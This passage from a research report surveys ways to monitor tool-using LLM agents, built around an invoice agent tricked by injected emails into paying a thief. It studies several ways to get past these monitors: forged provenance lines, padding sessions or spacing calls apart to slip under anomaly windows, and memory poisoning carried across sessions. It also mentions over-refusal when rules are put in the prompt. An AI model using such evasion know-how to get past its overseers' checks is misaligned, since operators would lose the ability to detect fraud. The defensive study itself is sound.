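The monitoring software seems reliable, because two other monitors, one independently developed and the other formally verified, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. The low figure for R-Judge is unsurprising, because many of its unsafe records involve bad advice or misinformation, which don't show up in the sequence of calls.

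The 70.1% is less impressive than it appears because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. The condition "no earlier approval" was therefore always true, and every call of a risky kind raised an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same result. STAC's longer conversations leave room for approvals, but only three of the 483 chains included one before the harmful step. The datasets have no timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs for the timed rules.

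A rule that reacts to every risky action is least useful where such actions are routine. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 11.1% of harmless runs, but also only 16.5% of attacks.

Sorting tools by name also caused errors. The program initially treated any name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore an approval. This included `invite_user_to_slack`, so inviting someone to the Slack workspace switched off every later alarm in that run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and reduced alarms on harmless runs from 31.7% to 29.3%. The invoice company has only four tools, so it should classify them by hand.

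In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, no rule fired until the harmful call itself. A harness that ran the monitor before executing each call could still have stopped these attacks. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

### What the payee rule added

Kekatos and colleagues then replaced the general rule about money with one close to the payee rule above. An account counted as known if it had appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in a structured record, not in ordinary text. For emails in AgentDojo's workspace tasks, they made a similar rule that the recipient had to appear in a directory field of an earlier result.

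| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule is clearly the better choice in banking, because it nearly halves false alarms while lowering detection by about nine percentage points. But GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, so the fall in its false alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0% is a drop from 11 alarms to 6. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo's undefended recordings, the median reduction was 8 percentage points, well below GPT-4o's 20. The payee rule could not have increased false alarms for any model, because it fires only where the old rule already did.

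The benefit also shrinks when other rules remain in use. When the payee and recipient rules were part of the full set of five, the share of harmless runs flagged across all of AgentDojo's task areas fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because other rules still flagged the same runs. Detection stayed at about 69%. A company that adds a precise rule should consider removing the crude ones that overlap with it.

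### Forged provenance

The payee rule depends on earlier results in the log, some of which contain text written by outsiders. If a thief's email contains a line formatted like a payment record, with the word "recipient" followed by the thief's account number, a simple monitor may add that account to its known payees.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this by planting one such line in the text available to each run that the rules had flagged. They reran only the monitor, so the test did not measure the line's effect on the agent. With the line in place, the monitor cleared 94.0% of the flagged banking runs and 99.0% of the flagged workspace runs. It cleared none when an ordinary sentence mentioned the account instead, because it ignored free text.

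Trusting only tool results wouldn't solve this problem, since the planted line itself arrives in a tool result when the agent reads its mail. The researchers instead required each value to come from the answer to a lookup that the agent had made:

```
known(p) ↔ ● ( lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p) )
```

Payee *p* is known if the agent earlier issued lookup *t* and the next event was a result of *t* that contained *p*. A planted line doesn't answer any lookup, so it no longer counts. With this change, the same forgeries cleared none of the flagged runs, and the rule flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before.

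The invoice company could apply this by trusting accounts only if they come from `get_transactions`. It would have to exclude accounts from `read_inbox`, which the agent also calls. It should also match each result to its lookup by `call_id`, because another event may come between them when several calls run at once.

The researchers note that the fix doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. There may be an easier way around it, because in their test the sender of an earlier payment also counted as known. If the company's payment history included incoming money, a thief might become known by sending it one euro before the attack. The company should count an account as known only if it has previously paid that account.

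To find out which recorded fields were responsible for the improvement, the researchers hid fields from the monitor and restored them in steps, using the banking runs:

| What the monitor could use | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged runs cleared by one forged line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action only | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Recipient as well | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
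| Link from value to lookup as well | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Approvals as well | Could not test | Could not test | Could not test |
| Times and changes of state as well | Could not test | Could not test | Could not test |

The second and third rows have identical rates until someone attacks the monitor, so a company that tests its rules only on ordinary recordings would have no reason to prefer the sound version. The researchers couldn't test the last two levels because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained an approval or a timestamp.

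### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. If the general rules performed as they did on AgentDojo, they would catch 70.1% of the harmful sessions, or about 7. They would also flag 29.3% of the other 9,990, which is about 2,927 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

*P*(harmful | alarm) = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)),

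where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the benign firing rate (the share of harmless runs with an alarm) and *h* is the share of sessions that are harmful. Here this is 0.24%, or one real case in about 420 alarms. The payee rule, with the banking rates, would find the same 7 cases among about 2,400 false alarms.

Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a modest share of them far outnumbers all the harmful ones. The result surprises people because 70.1% and 29.3% seem far apart. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about ordinary computer security and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

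At these rates, automatic blocking is impractical because it would interrupt nearly three in ten harmless sessions. Reviewing every alarm is also impractical, since at five minutes each it would take about 245 hours to find seven cases. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to sort sessions for human review, but the rules are weak even for that purpose. A reviewer working through the flagged sessions would find harmful ones only 2.4 times as often as one picking sessions at random.

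For half the alarms to be real, the benign firing rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or 7 false alarms in 9,990 harmless sessions. At that rate, the company might be justified in holding payments automatically until someone checks them. If it could accept nine false alarms for each real one, a rate of 0.63% would be enough, which would suit a small review team.

Existing test sets are too small to show that a rule is this precise. The 29.3% comes from 123 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even a rule that never fired on those 123 runs could raise false alarms in over 2% of harmless sessions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.07%, a company would need about 4,300 harmless sessions without an alarm. The invoice company can collect these from its own log if it has another way to check that they were harmless.

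The company can also reduce the work false alarms cause. If an accountant confirms a new supplier's account once and the monitor stores the answer, later payments to that account raise no alarm. The company would then need to check each new supplier, which a careful accounts department probably does anyway.

### Contracts with a lower false alarm rate

Checks that use more information about the task can come much closer to the rate a company needs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system in which each rule is a contract. The contract's *assumption* describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, and its *guarantee* describes what the agent must do in return. For the invoice agent, the assumption might be that the payment service supplies valid records, and the guarantee that the agent pays only accounts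 in those records. If something goes wrong, ContrAgent reports which of the two failed, which helps an investigator decide whether to examine the agent or the payment service.

The guarantees can depend on order ("no refund before a policy check"), history ("after the money-laundering check, nobody changes the file") or counts ("at most two transfers"). ContrAgent turns each contract into a small state machine. For the refund rule, the machine starts in a state that forbids refunds, and the policy check moves it to one that permits them. A refund in the first state is a violation, which the system can block before the tool runs. The same machine can check old logs. Separate counters store running totals, so a limit on the total paid would fit the design. But these counters belong to a session, so an agent could avoid the limit by splitting a payment across two sessions.

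The contracts reduced the success rate of recorded AgentDojo attacks against 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. They stopped about 71% of the attacks that had worked, which is close to the detection rate of the five general rules, but with far fewer false alarms. In the example of 10,000 sessions, they would raise about 7 real alarms and 80 false ones.

A company is unlikely to match the 0.8%, because the contracts relied on unusually good information. They blocked a call if its target came from a tool's output, the user hadn't named it, and it wasn't on a list of legitimate targets. The researchers took that list partly from AgentDojo's own record of what each task should change. A company has no such record, although a verified list of suppliers would serve a similar purpose. The researchers also report a success rate of 1.7% for contracts learned from recorded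 attacks, but they tested those contracts on the same attacks and don't present the figure as a prediction. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the lab's software, so an independent test would be valuable.

In tests with live agents on 280 customer-service tasks, an agent without supervision correctly avoided forbidden actions 32% of the time, compared with 98% under the system's contracts. The agent's success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised avoidance of forbidden actions to 94%, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64% because the agent refused too much.

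Some rule violations are harmless. In another set of recordings, Claude 3.7 broke a rule in 97% to 99% of the runs where it achieved the right outcome. The rule forbade writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. An alarm for that would be correct but almost useless to a fraud investigator, so the company should give each rule a severity and send only serious violations to the people who review payments.

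Other researchers are developing similar tools. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses the same rule language to check recorded runs and control live ones. *MENTOR* (2026) combines rules about order with limits on arguments, and blocks the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. *MENTOR* uses a language model to turn ordinary text into facts that the rules can check, and these may be wrong even when the logic is sound.

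### Learning the usual order of calls

Anomaly detection is meant to find harmful sequences that no rule forbids. It learns from past behaviour and flags whatever is unusual. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) presents a simple version for system calls, which also works on tool names.

Suppose a normal session of the invoice agent is `read_inbox`, `get_transactions`, `send_money`, `get_transactions`, where the last call confirms the payment. The detector slides a window of three calls along the session and records which calls follow which:

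| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | `get_transactions` | `send_money` |
| `get_transactions` | `send_money` | `get_transactions` |
| `send_money` | `get_transactions` | None |

The theft produces a different session: `read_inbox`, `add_payee`, `send_money`, `get_transactions`. The detector compares each pair of calls with the table:

- `read_inbox` followed directly by `add_payee` is new.
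- `read_inbox` followed two calls later by `send_money` is known.
- `add_payee` followed directly by `send_money` is new.
- `add_payee` followed two calls later by `get_transactions` is new.
- `send_money` followed directly by `get_transactions` is known.

Three of the five pairs are new, so the mismatch rate is 60%. A session of *L* calls, with a window that looks *k* calls ahead, has *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, which here is 2 × (4 − 1.5) = 5. The detector raises an alarm if the rate exceeds a threshold the company chooses.

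Forrest and colleagues trained their detector on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the table. With a window of six, successful attacks on `sendmail` and a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless forwarding loop, in which two addresses kept sending each other the same message, had a rate of 1.8%. A threshold low enough to catch the attack with the lowest rate would therefore also have flagged the loop.

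The method worked partly because a program like `sendmail` has fixed code, so its system calls come in a limited number of orders. An agent, by contrast, might check the payment history first for one invoice and last for the next. A new model version could also change the usual order of its calls, so the company would have to rebuild the table after each update. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour from real use as well as from artificial tests. Using real sessions would probably help here too, but they may already include an attack, which the detector would then learn as normal.

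A more basic problem is that the table contains only tool names. A genuine new supplier would produce the same three mismatches as the thief. In AgentDojo's paired banking runs, the legitimate and attacked sessions have the same three tool names in the same order, so the detector would treat them identically.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that used only the order of operations to find agents that leaked stored information by email. It flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions across 13 models, because an agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations as one that leaks data. The two differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector didn't use.

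### ChainWatch's hidden stages

ChainWatch, a design for a monitoring proxy by Narayan and colleagues, uses a more elaborate method to analyse a sequence of calls. It divides an attack into six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (sending out data or money). The stage isn't recorded anywhere, so the software infers it from 20 features of each call, such as whether the call reads or writes, how sensitive its arguments are, and how quickly it followed the previous one.

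The design uses a hidden Markov model for this inference. Such a model needs two kinds of probability: how likely each stage is to follow another, and how likely each stage is to produce a particular kind of call. Suppose the model has placed a call to `list_payees` in the trust-building stage, and the next call is `add_payee`. With invented probabilities, the comparison might be:

| Possible stage for `add_payee` | Chance of moving to this stage | Chance that this stage produces such a call | Product |
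|---|---|---|---|
| Trust building | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Escalation | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

Escalation has the larger product, so the model would output that stage, even though a move to it was unlikely beforehand. A full calculation compares possible stages across the whole session rather than one call at a time. Five rules then check the last ten calls. In the paper's bank fraud scenario, `add_payee` jumps two stages ahead, which triggers a warning for human review. The transfer after it triggers a critical alert, which would block the payment.

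ChainWatch is an untested design, and Narayan and colleagues haven't yet estimated the probabilities the model needs. They traced five published attack scenarios through the design by hand, choosing illustrative feature values, so ChainWatch has no detection rate or false alarm rate to use in the base-rate calculation.

The rule for critical alerts, as described, doesn't seem to cover the paper's own bank scenario. The alert is supposed to fire when an agent reads sensitive data at a late stage and then sends it out, but the only late-stage call before the transfer is `add_payee`, which writes data. The model's six stages are also all stages of an attack, with no separate state for ordinary work. It would therefore have to assign a payment to a genuine new supplier to one of these stages, quite possibly the same stage as the theft.

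### Detectors with measured results

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested several detectors of this general type, trained on recorded sessions labelled as harmless or attacked. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a short code computed from the arguments scored 0.640. It scored 0.917 when it could also use the text of arguments and results. A simpler method, which averaged the text features and fed them to a set of decision trees, scored 0.975, catching 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagging 7.1% of harmless ones. The content of the calls was therefore much more informative than their order, and the better detectors could not be used on a log that stores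 arguments only as hashes.

With 10 harmful sessions in 10,000, those rates would give about 9 real alarms and 709 false ones. That is far fewer false alarms than 2,927, but the false alarm rate is still about eleven times what it would need to be for one alarm in ten to be real. The detectors also classify a session only after it has ended, so they could help an auditor but couldn't stop the payment.

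Several of Zavrak's other results suggest that performance in a company would be worse:

- With only names, lengths and codes, the score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 if sessions from the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. The detector had apparently learned to recognise tasks, not attacks.
- On a second dataset with shorter sessions, the best score was 0.784, and that detector flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions.
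- One detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both a call's arguments and its results, but only 36.8% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Replacing a supplier's account number with a thief's is a change of the second kind.
- All the attacks in the main dataset targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may partly have recognised that model's writing style.

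Similar caution applies to other published scores. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for calls in an unexpected order and calls whose contents don't fit together. Zavrak reports that it achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) above 0.94, but needed labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector, trained on synthetic OpenTelemetry traces, flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

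Benchmarks can also contain accidental clues. AgentDojo's attack templates put planted text between a particular pair of tags. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that looking for those tags caught every unsafe action in its AgentDojo data, with a false alarm rate of 37.0%. Also, 40 of the 51 tool names appeared only in safe examples or only in unsafe ones. A detector could score well by memorising these details and then fail on an email from an attacker who doesn't use the tags. *AgentDrift* (2026) checked its own dataset for such clues with a deliberately crude detector that ignored the order of calls. The detector flagged 10.5% of harmless runs.

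AgentDojo runs contain only three to five calls, which Shavit considers too few for learning an agent's habits. Shavit therefore joined tasks into sessions of about 51 calls for a separate test, in which the detector of unusual behaviour began scoring at the twentieth event. The theft from the invoice company took fewer than five calls, so such a detector could miss it entirely if it came at the start of a session.

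### Attackers who imitate ordinary sessions

An attacker who knows what normal sessions look like can try to produce one. Suppose the invoice agent usually handles a new supplier by calling `read_inbox`, `add_payee`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. If the thief's email leads the agent through those four calls, the session will match the table of normal pairs. Forrest and colleagues conceded from the start that their method misses attacks that produce only normal system calls.

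Padding a session with extra calls can also help an attacker by lowering the mismatch rate. Three mismatches among five pairs give a rate of 60%, but the same three in a session of 50 calls give about 3%. Detectors that examine only a short run of calls have a related weakness, because an attacker could put enough harmless calls between two suspicious ones that they never appear in the same window. ChainWatch's rules use a window of ten calls, and one of the detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reads only the last 16 calls in order.

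One reply is that the attacker won't know the details. Narayan and colleagues assume that attackers can't work out ChainWatch's thresholds and window sizes, and Forrest and colleagues hoped that each site would have its own table of normal behaviour. This would probably stop some attackers, but it's a weak defence for an invoice agent, whose ordinary routine is easy to guess. It's weaker still if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because its prompt may still contain its earlier calls.

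It's also harder to imitate a sequence through an agent than to write one directly. A thief who sends an email doesn't control the agent's calls and depends on the model to follow the whole script. A longer script has more chances to fail and gives other checks more instructions to detect. This seems plausible but needs testing against current models, which can follow long instructions well.

An attacker can imitate the order of calls more easily than the values in them. To steal money, the attacker must get the agent to pay an account the attacker controls. Even if the attacker copies the company's usual sequence exactly, that account number won't appear in the company's past payments unless the attacker has managed to put it there. The payee rule is therefore a better basis for holding a payment than an unusual order of calls. Anomaly detection is still worth running for attacks that no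 rule covers, as long as its alarms go to a reviewer and don't block anything.

Rules about values work only as well as the monitor can trace those values. The provenance check by Xiao and colleagues compares text, so it doesn't track information that the model has rewritten. An account number might also pass through a saved note or a second agent before it reaches `send_money`, and a monitor that reads only the final session would have no record of the email it came from.

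## Following data and authority across agents, memory and sessions

An investigator may be unable to explain a payment even with a log of every tool call in the session. Suppose the clerk starts a long session by writing "don't pay the paper supplier until I've settled the March complaint". The agent works through forty other invoices, and the conversation grows too long for the model. The harness replaces the older messages with a summary that omits the clerk's instruction, and the agent pays the paper supplier 2,100 euros.

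The log entry for this payment contains a permitted tool, a known payee and an amount under the limit. The model no longer had the clerk's instruction when it proposed the payment, but no tool call records that. If the company kept the conversation, the investigator can find the instruction in it and might conclude that the agent ignored it.

A complete list of tool calls, with the decision and approval for each, is enough to find a plain breach such as 7,200 euros sent without approval. Explaining why an agent made a permitted call often also requires a record of what the harness did between calls.

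### What the harness moves between calls

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state into four stores. The *working context* is the prompt, together with data that the server running the model caches about it. The *session history* is the full transcript of one run. *Persistent memory* survives from one session to the next. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, which for the invoice agent means the inbox, the payee list and the bank account. They then list eight *transfers*, in which the harness moves information between these stores or to another agent:

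| Transfer | What the harness does | What could go wrong at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts a tool's result into the prompt | The result contains a thief's instruction |
| Context assembly | Adds rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories to the prompt | An outdated memory comes back as if it were current |
| Compaction | Replaces old messages with a summary | The summary omits the clerk's instruction |
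| Memory write | Saves something for later sessions | It saves a false account number |
| Consolidation | Merges saved memories | The merged note omits that a stranger supplied the number |
| Action | Runs a tool call | The agent pays without authority |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier point after an error | An approval looks unused although the bank has paid |
| Delegation | Gives a task to another agent | The other agent gets wider permissions than it needs |

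A tool-call log covers actions and, if it keeps the results, most observations. The other transfers usually leave no entry.

Some of these faults seem to be common. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, software that summarised long conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the prompt preserved most of them. In another set of tests, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim during consolidation but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use.

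Deleted text can still affect an agent after a rollback. Suppose a check flags the fake reminder from the paper supplier, and the harness returns the conversation to the point before the agent read it. The server running the model may still hold cached calculations for the deleted email, and these can influence the next response. Researchers found that cached calculations of this kind changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session's state through the rollback, so many companies won't encounter it. But a company that uses a commercial model often can't check whether it is affected, because the provider hides the cache.

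### A record for every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write one record at each transfer, always in the same format. It has six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and a digest of the previous record.
2. Who acted, for which principal, and under which permission and approval, including how often anyone has used that approval.
3. Identifiers, hashes and labels for each piece of text that went in. The labels give its trustworthiness and its sensitivity.
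4. The same for each piece that came out, with pointers to full copies stored elsewhere.
5. The checks that the harness ran, their results, and any constraints from the user that still apply.
6. For actions and rollbacks, which saved versions of the environment, conversation and memory belong with which server cache.

For the clerk's lost instruction, an abridged record might look like this:

```
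transfer    compaction, step 61, session-2026-04-02-05
actor       harness, for clerk-17
input       message-1 (user), result of call-112 (outside-sender)
output      summary-3 (outside-sender)
constraint  "don't pay paper-supplier until complaint settled"
check       constraint present in summary-3?  no
```

An investigator can now see that the instruction disappeared at step 61. The harness could also have responded to the failed check by restoring the instruction before the agent paid.

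The summary combines the clerk's words with an outsider's email, so it receives the lower of their two trust labels. After a few summaries, almost everything in the prompt may have that label, and a rule triggered by untrusted text would apply to every payment. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or labelling each claim in the summary.

Most of the checks are simple comparisons, such as confirming that an invoice number appears both before and after compaction. Deciding whether a paraphrase preserves the clerk's instruction requires a model, and text planted in an email could manipulate that model too. The recommendation is therefore to extract the constraints from the user's messages before any outside text enters the prompt.

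### What the extra records caught

Shah and Kathrotia built this design in Python for the 240-run test in which a log of tool calls missed reused approvals. Besides 120 harmless runs, the test had six families of deliberate faults, with 20 runs in each:

- an instruction planted in a tool result, with a forged source
- a user's constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that lost its source's limits in consolidation
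- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server cache in place
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or used untrusted data

They compared four kinds of log:

| Log | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All transfers, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
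| All transfers, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The simple checks missed only constraints that paraphrasing removed. The OpenTelemetry log performed poorly on harmless runs because it had no lasting record of approvals, so properly approved actions looked suspicious.

The extra records take little time to write and little space to store. The median time to write one was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. These times exclude the model checks, each of which adds a model call. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a session with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte.

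Removing groups of fields reduced the share of faults that the full record traced to the right step:

| Fields removed | Faults traced to the right step | Runs lost out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | None |
| Where text came from and went (groups 3 and 4) | 48.3% | 60 |
| Approvals and links to the server cache (groups 2 and 6) | 65.0% | 40 |
| Changes made by rewriting (group 5) | 83.3% | 18 |

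The three losses add up to 118 runs, the same number that the full record traced. They also match the sizes of the fault families, which have 20 runs each: three families concern where text came from, two concern approvals or the cache, and one concerns rewriting, less two runs that the full record missed. One would expect this if each fault had been built to need one particular group of fields. Because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them, the 98.3% result mostly shows that the software works as intended.

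The comparison with tool calls also somewhat understates what a good tool-call log can detect. A log with an approval identifier, an execution count and provenance fields in each entry would probably catch some of the faults that the bare log missed. The 120 harmless runs produced no false alarms, but they are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design needs testing on live agents.

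The test still supports the narrower conclusion that a fault in compaction, memory or rollback can't be traced from a log that records nothing about those operations. A company with limited time could start with the fields that record where text came from, which were needed for half of the successful traces.

### Forbidden paths between tools

Once the harness records where text came from, a program can use that record to block a tool call. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which does this with labels, a graph and a short list of rules.

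Before the agent runs, somebody labels each tool by what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute) and how sensitive the operation is. The labels also record whether the tool's results contain personal data and whether those results are trusted or unfiltered. Agents and document databases get labels too. Ji and colleagues had a language model suggest the labels and people correct them.

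SEAgent then draws a graph as the agent works, adding an arrow whenever a request, message or result passes from one participant to another. In the theft, the graph would contain this path:

```
read_inbox -> invoice agent -> add_payee
```

A rule has a path, conditions on the labels along it, and an action: allow, deny or ask the user. One rule denies any path from a tool with external, unfiltered results to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another denies any path from an untrusted agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them, which covers the confused deputy problem. The system tries the most specific rules first and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call.

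SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks. Without it, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time on AgentDojo, and the success rate reached 80% for one type of attack on InjecAgent. On harmless tasks from API-Bank, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

The invoice company would get far more false alarms than that. An ordinary payment starts with an invoice that an outsider emailed, so it follows the path `read_inbox -> invoice agent -> send_money`. If the company labelled its inbox as external and unfiltered, as it should, the rule would deny almost all of these payments. The API-Bank result must mean that few of those tasks followed such a path. AgentDojo has banking tasks of this kind, but Ji and colleagues didn't use it to measure how often SEAgent obstructs harmless work.

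This happens because SEAgent labels whole tools, so a supplier's invoice and a thief's email get the same label when both come from `read_inbox`. The company could change `deny` to `ask`, but then the clerk would have to confirm nearly every payment. A better rule would let the outside email determine the amount but not the account number. That requires labels on individual values, like the provenance fields in the log entry. SEAgent's rules can also test a tool's arguments, so a company could add part of this restriction itself.

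SEAgent assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents escalate only when hostile text prompts them to. It therefore doesn't cover the invoice agent's two transfers of 3,600 euros after a refusal, and none of its published rules adds up payments. The evidence for it on several agents is also thin. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence on a single case, the smart-lock attack. Their larger multi-agent benchmark left out the labels and rules and measured only task success, speed and cost.

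### What a delegation record carries

In a variant of the example, the company splits the work between two agents. The clerk still instructs the invoice agent, which has the authority to pay up to 5,000 euros per transfer, but a separate payment agent now makes the transfers. The clerk asks for the cleaning company's 3,600-euro invoice to be paid, and the invoice agent delegates the transfer. The harness could write this record:

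```json
{
  "delegation_id": "delegation-12",
  "parent_call": "call-131",
  "original_user": "clerk-17",
  "original_request": "message-1",
  "from": "invoice-agent-04",
  "to": "payment-agent-02",
  "task": "pay the cleaning company's March invoice",
  "permissions_held": {"tools": ["add_payee", "send_money"],
                       "max_eur_per_transfer": 5000},
  "permissions_passed": {"tools": ["send_money"],
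                         "recipient": "bank-account-4471",
                         "max_eur_per_transfer": 3600, "uses": 1},
  "inputs": {"recipient": "call-130 (get_transactions)",
             "amount_eur": "call-129 (read_inbox)"},
  "expires_at": "2026-04-02T10:00:00Z"
}
```

The payment agent's `send_money` entry then has `delegation-12` as its parent. Without this record, the entry would say only that the payment agent made a permitted transfer at the invoice agent's request. An auditor would lose three things:

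- **The original user.** The clerk gave no instruction to the payment agent, so its log has no reason to mention clerk-17. If the invoice agent serves ten clerks, the auditor can't tell which of them to ask.
- **The narrowed permissions.** If the payment agent sends 4,900 euros to another account, the record makes this a plain breach, which a program can detect. Without the record, the transfer is within the usual limit and looks normal.
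- **The parent call.** The auditor can't get from the payment to the email behind it, except by matching times and amounts.

Narrowing permissions would not stop the theft if a fake reminder deceived the invoice agent. That agent would put the thief's account in `permissions_passed`, so the payment agent would be permitted to pay it. The `inputs` field would still show that the account number came from `read_inbox`.

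*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how context gets lost in such a chain. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that its task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. A delegation record would have included the read-only permission, so the finance agent's harness could have refused the payment.

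This works only if software enforces the narrowing. In *AgentCap*, a request to delegate more than the delegator holds is malformed, so no valid token can exist for it. When an agent makes a call, the system follows the chain back to the original grant. At every step it checks that the signature is valid, that the permissions narrowed, and that nobody has revoked them. A company can also set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may be.

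Common software for building agents does little of this unless a developer adds it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three recorded a delegation chain or narrowed permissions by default, and the MCP specification provided only part of what was needed. Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who took over the second agent could reach all 8,100 if the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 if each delegation was narrowed to its task. This is a fair illustration of how much a shared credential exposes, although the result follows almost directly from the set-up and both researchers work for a company that sells such controls.

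Delegation to another company's agent needs stronger evidence, because either side might later dispute it. Suppose an outside provider runs the payment agent and signs each record of who delegated to it. Anyone who steals the provider's key can then sign a false record that the invoice company ordered a payment. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared three designs and found that only the one requiring both companies' signatures rejected such a record. In a small test on one machine, that design increased the mean time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. Two signatures prove that both companies' systems authorised the delegation, but not that the payment was proper. Liu and Yu consider a simpler linked record appropriate within a single company.

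The two companies would also have to agree on a format. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, each agent and each outside service write their own records, and that every request include a shared trace identifier and references to earlier events. An auditor could then assemble the chain without a central observer. The proposal is still a draft, so for now the companies have to agree on the fields themselves.

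### One session stores, another acts

A delegation record connects two agents that work at the same time. Memory can connect sessions that are weeks apart. Suppose the invoice agent has a persistent memory, and on Monday the clerk asks it to list new mail. One email says that the paper supplier has changed banks. The harness saves a note with the new account number, as it does with other facts about suppliers. On Friday the clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier's April invoice of 4,900 euros. The tool calls are:

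```
Monday   call-201  read_inbox
Friday   call-240  get_transactions
Friday   call-241  add_payee    paper-supplier-new
Friday   call-242  send_money   paper-supplier-new  4,900 EUR
```

Monday's log contains no payment, so a reviewer has no reason to examine it closely. Searching Friday's log, which contains no email, won't reveal where the account number came from. Comparing the two logs doesn't prove a connection either, because saving and recalling the note weren't tool calls and so weren't logged.

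*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, expresses the mechanism in two equations:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

When session *t* ends, the update *U* combines the old memory *M*ₜ₋₁ with the session's events, *τ*ₜ, to produce a new memory. When a session starts, the retrieval step *ρ* selects whatever seems relevant to the new task *x*ₜ and adds it to the prompt as *c*ₜ. The attacker adds text to one tool result in one session and changes nothing afterwards. A log of tool calls covers part of each *τ*ₜ, but *U* and *ρ* run in the harness, so the log doesn't record the two steps that carried the account number from Monday to Friday.

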